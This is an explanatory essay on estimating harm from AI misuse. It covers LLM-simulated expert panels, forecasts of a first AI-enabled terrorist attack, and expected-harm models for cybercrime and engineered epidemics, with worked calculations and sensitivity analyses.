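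To check accuracy, the researchers asked the panels to predict how often particular AI agents succeed on three hacking benchmarks, given the results of other agents. The two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other agents missed by 12 to 20 points. Most of this skill disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the models relied on what they knew about the agents. The models' stated ranges were too narrow and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

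For quantities with no known answer, the model's estimates were compared with those of human panels. In one earlier study, two groups of human experts estimated how likely someone with a given AI model was to succeed in developing malware. The two groups differed from each other by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by 5.0. Agreement was poorest on counts, such as the number of criminals who would attempt an attack and how often each would try. Trials can't measure these quantities, and analysts most need a substitute for them.

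Five copies of one model also don't give five independent estimates. After the facilitator's feedback, estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by 0.5 points on average, while estimates from the same character played by different models differed by 4.4. Close agreement within one panel therefore means little, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at disagreement between models instead.

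One mistake in their study would be easy to make with people too. A question asked how much victims pay in ransom when they do pay, and came with the information that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. Most of the artificial panellists started from the product of these figures, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the panellists' written reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. Repeating the question with a human panel could have caused months of delay.

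### Predictions about a first attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defines a major event as terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the first such event to involve an open-weight model or a poorly guarded closed one.

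This prediction rules out only well-guarded closed models, and nobody can score it until an attack happens. It describes the form an attack would take, but not how likely one is. Casper's view that something will eventually happen has no deadline, so no length of time without an incident could refute it.

Scoring a prediction about AI-enabled harm would also require agreement on whether AI enabled the attack. The Binance theft exceeded $1 billion and involved an AI tool, but it was not terrorism, and investigators can't say whether it would have failed without the tool. The prediction needs a rule for such cases, for instance that a named panel decides whether the attackers could have succeeded without AI.

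Casper also predicted that open models might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, which is easier to check. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already close in November, scoring 74.7 on ExploitBench compared with 78.0 for Mythos 5. Experts can build a track record with forecasts like this, although these forecasts cover what models can do, not what people do with them.

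### Numbers for events without precedent

Critics object that nobody can be calibrated on events that have never happened. A person is calibrated if things they call 1% likely happen about 1% of the time, and checking this takes many cases. Years without such an event, like the four since ChatGPT's release, provide little evidence about whose estimates are better. Suppose one group puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. Someone who initially thought both equally likely to be right would, after ten years without an epidemic, give the first group only a 53% chance of being right. The 2022 tournament showed that success on related questions doesn't make up for this lack of evidence.

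Defenders of expert estimates usually reply that decisions can't wait for data. Hemming and Burgman (2018) make this case for ecology in *Who to Trust?*, because managers in that field often have to act on incomplete information. A developer that publishes a model's weights without estimating the added harm still acts as if that harm were smaller than the benefits. Writing down an estimate at least lets other people challenge it.

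The reply is a good reason to ask experts, but it doesn't make their answers accurate. Suppose that a disaster would kill 100,000 people and that the benefits of a release are worth 500 lives a year. The release is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly probability of a disaster. If the three invented experts above were estimating the increase from this release, their median would be 0.1 points, which is low enough to justify it, and their mean would be 0.53, which is slightly too high. When switching from one defensible average to another reverses the decision, the panel hasn't settled it, however carefully the organisers ran the rounds.

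Expert estimates are more dependable when the experts also say in advance which evidence would change their minds, because someone can then collect that evidence. Parry and colleagues' respondents have already said how a second laboratory trial would affect their estimates. If a quarter of novices succeeded with 2026 models and only 5% succeeded without them, the median forecaster would have to change their estimate to 0.7% or explain why they hadn't.

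## Models that turn the pieces into an expected harm

An expert who gives a single figure for the risk of an epidemic is combining guesses about how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how many would die. A *risk model* estimates these quantities separately and then multiplies them. The analyst can take each estimate from the best available source, such as crime statistics for the number of attempts, a trial for the chance of success, and an expert panel for anything nobody has measured.

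### A worked example

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victims $10 million. Expected harm is then

1,000 × 0.02 × $10 million = $200 million a year.

If AI raises the number of attempts by 20% and the success rate to 3%, expected harm becomes 1,200 × 0.03 × $10 million = $360 million. The extra $160 million has three parts:

| Source of the increase | Calculation | Added harm |
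|---|---|---|
| More attempts, at the old success rate | 200 × 0.02 × $10 million | $40 million |
| Higher success rate, for the original attempts | 1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million | $100 million |
| Higher success rate, for the extra attempts | 200 × 0.01 × $10 million | $20 million |

A trial could detect the rise from 2% to 3%, but an analyst who used only that result would report $100 million and miss the other $60 million.

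The last $20 million arises only when both changes happen, which complicates the choice of precautions. Keeping attempts at 1,000 would prevent $60 million of harm, and keeping the success rate at 2% would prevent $120 million. These figures add up to $180 million, which is $20 million more than the harm AI added, because both include the same $20 million.

### Ten kinds of cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula to express AI developers' differing danger thresholds in dollars of expected harm a year. They start from a world without AI, in which cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). The figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and data on cybersecurity spending.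 It therefore includes the cost of defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of this estimate.

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each, they assume how many extra attempts a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause, and how many of those would succeed. Three of the ten look like this:

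| | Password phishing | Business email fraud | Ransomware against large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts without AI | 80 million | 2 million | 50,000 |
| Success rate without AI | 10% | 17% | 50% |
| Loss per success | $10,000 | $250,000 | $4 million |
| Extra attempts with AI | 16 million | 300,000 | 5,000 |
| Success rate of extra attempts | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| Added harm | $19.2 billion | $15 billion | $12 billion |

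All ten together add $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public service. Anterola and colleagues then multiply this by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The last column shows how the result changes across the baseline's interval.

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
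| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Service for vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier of 2 for open weights has no source. If it were 1.1, publishing the weights would add $6.8 billion to the harm from a public hosted service, instead of $67.9 billion. The model provides no evidence on how much worse open weights are than a hosted service, because that multiplier is one of its inputs. It also uses a pre-AI baseline, so the $135.8 billion is not the harm from publishing one more AI model when similar ones are already available.

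Anterola and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They describe all the model's parameter values as their own illustrative priors, meaning starting assumptions, and say they chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. They also point out that two ways of estimating the success rate for attacks on large firms disagree. The 60% rate comes from a simulated network on which Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, but multiplying estimated success rates for the individual steps gives 8.4%. Using 8.4% lowers the total only from $67.9 billion to about $52.4 billion, because almost three-quarters of the total comes from less skilled attacks such as phishing and email fraud.

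A larger gap is that the $67.9 billion covers only the extra attempts and assumes that criminals who were already active succeed no more often than before. In the worked example, this would mean counting $60 million (200 × 0.03 × $10 million) and leaving out the $100 million from the original attempts. If existing attackers also reached the higher success rates that Anterola and colleagues assume for the six less sophisticated kinds of attack, AI would add about $164 billion.

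Defensive use of AI would lower the total, but the main calculation leaves it out. Anterola and colleagues test defences that stop up to 75% of the added harm from less skilled attacks, which lowers the total to $30.7 billion. But defenders could also use the model to stop attacks that would have happened without AI. Cutting the original $500 billion by 14% would by itself cancel the $67.9 billion of added harm.

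The paper compares its results with two state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require developers to address catastrophic risks, defined as contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The paper estimates that a public service would add more than $1 billion in harm even with the lowest baseline. To stay below that with the central baseline, a developer would have to reduce exposure to 1.5% of what public access allows.

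However, the $1 billion in SB-53 refers to a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, while their total covers a year of mostly small ones. The phishing figure, for example, represents 1.9 million thefts of $10,000 each. Only two of the ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion per success on average, and by the paper's estimates AI adds one success of either kind about every 380 years. Incidents above $1 billion would be more frequent than that, since some attacks in other categories would also pass the threshold. Still, the $67.9 billion total is almost useless for estimating how often AI would cause a disaster of the kind the law describes.

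### From test scores to attack steps

Anterola and colleagues took some of their step-by-step figures from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the organisation SaferAI. The report models nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss per success. For example, 10 attackers who each made 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of $0.8 million per success, would cause an expected harm of about $102 million a year.

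To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the one before, and the model multiplies these chances. Small improvements at several steps can therefore greatly increase the overall chance of success. If an attack has five steps with a 60% chance each, 7.8% of attempts succeed. If AI raises each chance to 70%, 16.8% succeed, more than twice as many.

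The researchers link these steps to test scores by asking what attackers could do with an AI able to solve a particular test problem. The problems come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. A complete set would require 50 estimates from each expert, given ten quantities to estimate and five problems from each test. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while playing five different specialists.

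A *Monte Carlo simulation* then combines the answers. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure. Using only one expert's ranges in each round preserves any tendency of that expert to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout.

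With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. No single quantity accounted for most of the increase across scenarios.

The sizes of the increases are much less certain. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of counts and losses were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the model multiplies the estimates. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the loss per success were all 70% lower, the estimated total harm would be about 37 times lower.

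Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their advice is sound, because eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, and in the one scenario that allows a comparison, simulated experts gave much lower estimates than people did. Cybench, one of the two tests, can also barely distinguish between leading models, because AI now solves about 93% of it, according to Anterola and colleagues.

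### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

Anterola and colleagues also tried to model biological attacks, but concluded that there was too little evidence to produce a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection. The chances of completing each stage multiply, so even perfect advice on planning adds little if the attacker will probably fail at the physical work. Some stages have alternative routes, which makes them easier to complete than an estimate for one route suggests. For example, if an attacker has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

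The main difficulty with these models is that there is no modern record of sophisticated attacks to use in estimating any of these chances. For cybercrime, incident data can eventually correct a bad estimate. For biology, there have been almost no attempts, and nobody has observed a success rate for the whole chain. No available test combines sufficient difficulty, independent validation and coverage of every stage.

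*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, estimates the expected harm from attackers who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It covers only people working alone or in groups of up to five, without a terrorist organisation or state behind them. The scenario starts with a hypothetical trial in which AI raises the share of science and technology graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. It also assumes that AI helps graduates write attack plans that security specialists would rate as satisfactory. The table shows the report's central estimates, with an arrow where AI changes them.

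| | Biology PhDs | Science and technology graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also overcome obstacles such as detection | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Multiplying the values without AI in the middle column gives 20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.03 per million, or about 0.0016 attacks a year by graduates. The three groups together would carry out about 0.008 attacks a year. Righetti assumes that an attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. In Righetti's simulations, AI raises the yearly risk of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

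It would be easy to attribute this whole increase to the 10-point gain among graduates, but the scenario also changes four other inputs. Adding the changes one at a time to the central estimates shows how much each contributes:

| Change | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.59% |
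| Other people's laboratory success rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Twice as many graduates and other people try | 1.14% |

Only about a third of the increase comes from the gain that the trial would measure, though the exact shares depend on the order of the rows because the changes multiply. The rest comes from Righetti's other assumptions, about effects the trial would not measure. These assumptions are plausible, since an AI that can coach graduates would probably help other people too, and more people might try something that looked achievable. But the scenario is hypothetical, and the results of the real eight-week trial make a 10-point gain unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

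Righetti's figures of 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it are medians of the simulated values. Expected harm is a mean, which is higher here because a few simulations produce very large death tolls. The 90% range with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the simulated values follow a lognormal distribution, as multiplied quantities often do, the mean is about four times the median. AI would then add roughly 50,000 expected deaths a year, rather than the 12,000 obtained by subtracting the medians. As when averaging the estimates of a panel of experts, the mean depends heavily on the most extreme values, for which there is the least evidence.

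Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was also 2,000 deaths a year without AI, but only 8,000 with it. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their broad agreement is weak independent support for the model.

### Which input matters most?

A *sensitivity analysis* changes one input at a time and records how much the result changes. This one starts from about 24,000 added deaths a year, the product of Righetti's central estimates. The ranges in the first four rows follow Righetti's own uncertainty, though the first does so only approximately. The range in the last row is only illustrative.

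| Input | Range | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would try | A tenth to ten times the central estimate | 2,400–243,000 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 1,000–97,000 |
| Share who overcome other obstacles | 40–100% of PhDs, 10–70% of others | 10,000–62,000 |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 10–40% | 12,000–49,000 |
| Graduates' gain in laboratory success | 1 to 20 points | 10,000–40,000 |

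The largest source of uncertainty in expected harm is the share of people who would try to cause an epidemic. Both this share and the number of deaths per epidemic vary by a factor of 100, but the range for deaths extends less far above its central estimate. Most of the uncertainty would remain even if we could measure perfectly how much AI helps in the laboratory.

We have very little evidence about how many people would try. Righetti knows of about two comparable cases among graduates in 30 years, which implies 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Assassination attempts on US presidents are about ten times as common, at roughly 0.1 per million Americans a year. Some forecasters in a survey gave figures as high as 100 per million, but Righetti suspects they misread the question. Police and intelligence agencies may know of plots that never became public, so they could probably improve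 this estimate more than another trial could.

Testing inputs one at a time can also miss their combined effect. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their rate of attempts rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### The estimate of 100,000 lives a year

A less formal estimate of the harm from open-weight models is much higher. In 2025, a contributor to an online forum estimated that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The estimate is relative to a world in which no such model is open and closed models have good safeguards, so it covers open release in general, not the addition of one more model to those already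 available.

The contributor started from COVID-19, assuming it killed about 30 million people, and thought that open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or a deadlier average pandemic. The contributor called the estimate very uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many reasonably competent people would attempt an attack. Publicity after a first attack could also inspire imitators.

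Another forum user compared the figure with the historical record. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year, or 2.36 million people at the 2025 population. An extra 100,000 deaths would be an increase of 4.2%. The user did not know whether that was too high or too low, and the comparison can't settle it because past deaths are a poor guide to how often people would start epidemics deliberately. Even an increase this large would be nearly impossible to detect in mortality statistics, since deaths from epidemics vary enormously from year to year.

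A stronger objection is that terrorists already have simpler ways to kill many people and rarely use them, which suggests that very few want to cause as many deaths as possible. The contributor agreed that this greatly reduces the risk but thought a few competent attempts were still possible. So this estimate, like Righetti's, depends mainly on intent.

The contributor thought that open models also help outside researchers make AI safer, and so could prevent more deaths than they cause. For that reason, the contributor did not conclude that people worried about AI should campaign against open weights at this level of capability. Someone who accepts the 100,000 figure but doubts the safety benefit would reach the opposite conclusion.

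### False precision or correctable assumptions?

Critics worry that such figures look more exact than they are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that numerical estimates are not always feasible or appropriate, and describes an alternative, the UK's National Risk Register, which sorts threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks into broad categories of likelihood and impact. Broad categories would suit Righetti's result, since the top of the 90% range with AI is about 250 times the bottom.

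Supporters reply that people can check a number and correct it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that it is very hard to disprove a claim that AI will "significantly" increase harm. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and yearly losses barely change, its makers know they have to revise it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that quantitative models can identify the main causes of uncertainty and of disagreement between experts.

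The published models support part of this reply. Because Anterola and colleagues printed every input, readers can see that they left existing attackers' gains out of the total and calculate that including those gains would add about $96 billion. Readers can also work out from Righetti's table that most of the increase in epidemic risk comes from assumptions beyond the 10-point gain. Nobody could have discovered either fact if the reports had only called the risk "significant".

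Events are much less likely to correct the estimates. The $67.9 billion is a 14% increase on a baseline that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so no loss data could confirm or refute it. The biological estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten for decades without anyone being able to tell. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that data for validating such models are scarce.

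The charge of false precision is therefore fair when someone quotes only the central figure, but much weaker when the modellers show whether a decision would change across the plausible range. Anterola and colleagues' central estimate for a service limited to vetted users stays below $1 billion only if the true multipliers are less than about three times those assumed. For a public service, the added harm exceeds $1 billion at every baseline in their range, but this result would reverse if defenders with the same model prevented 14% of existing losses.
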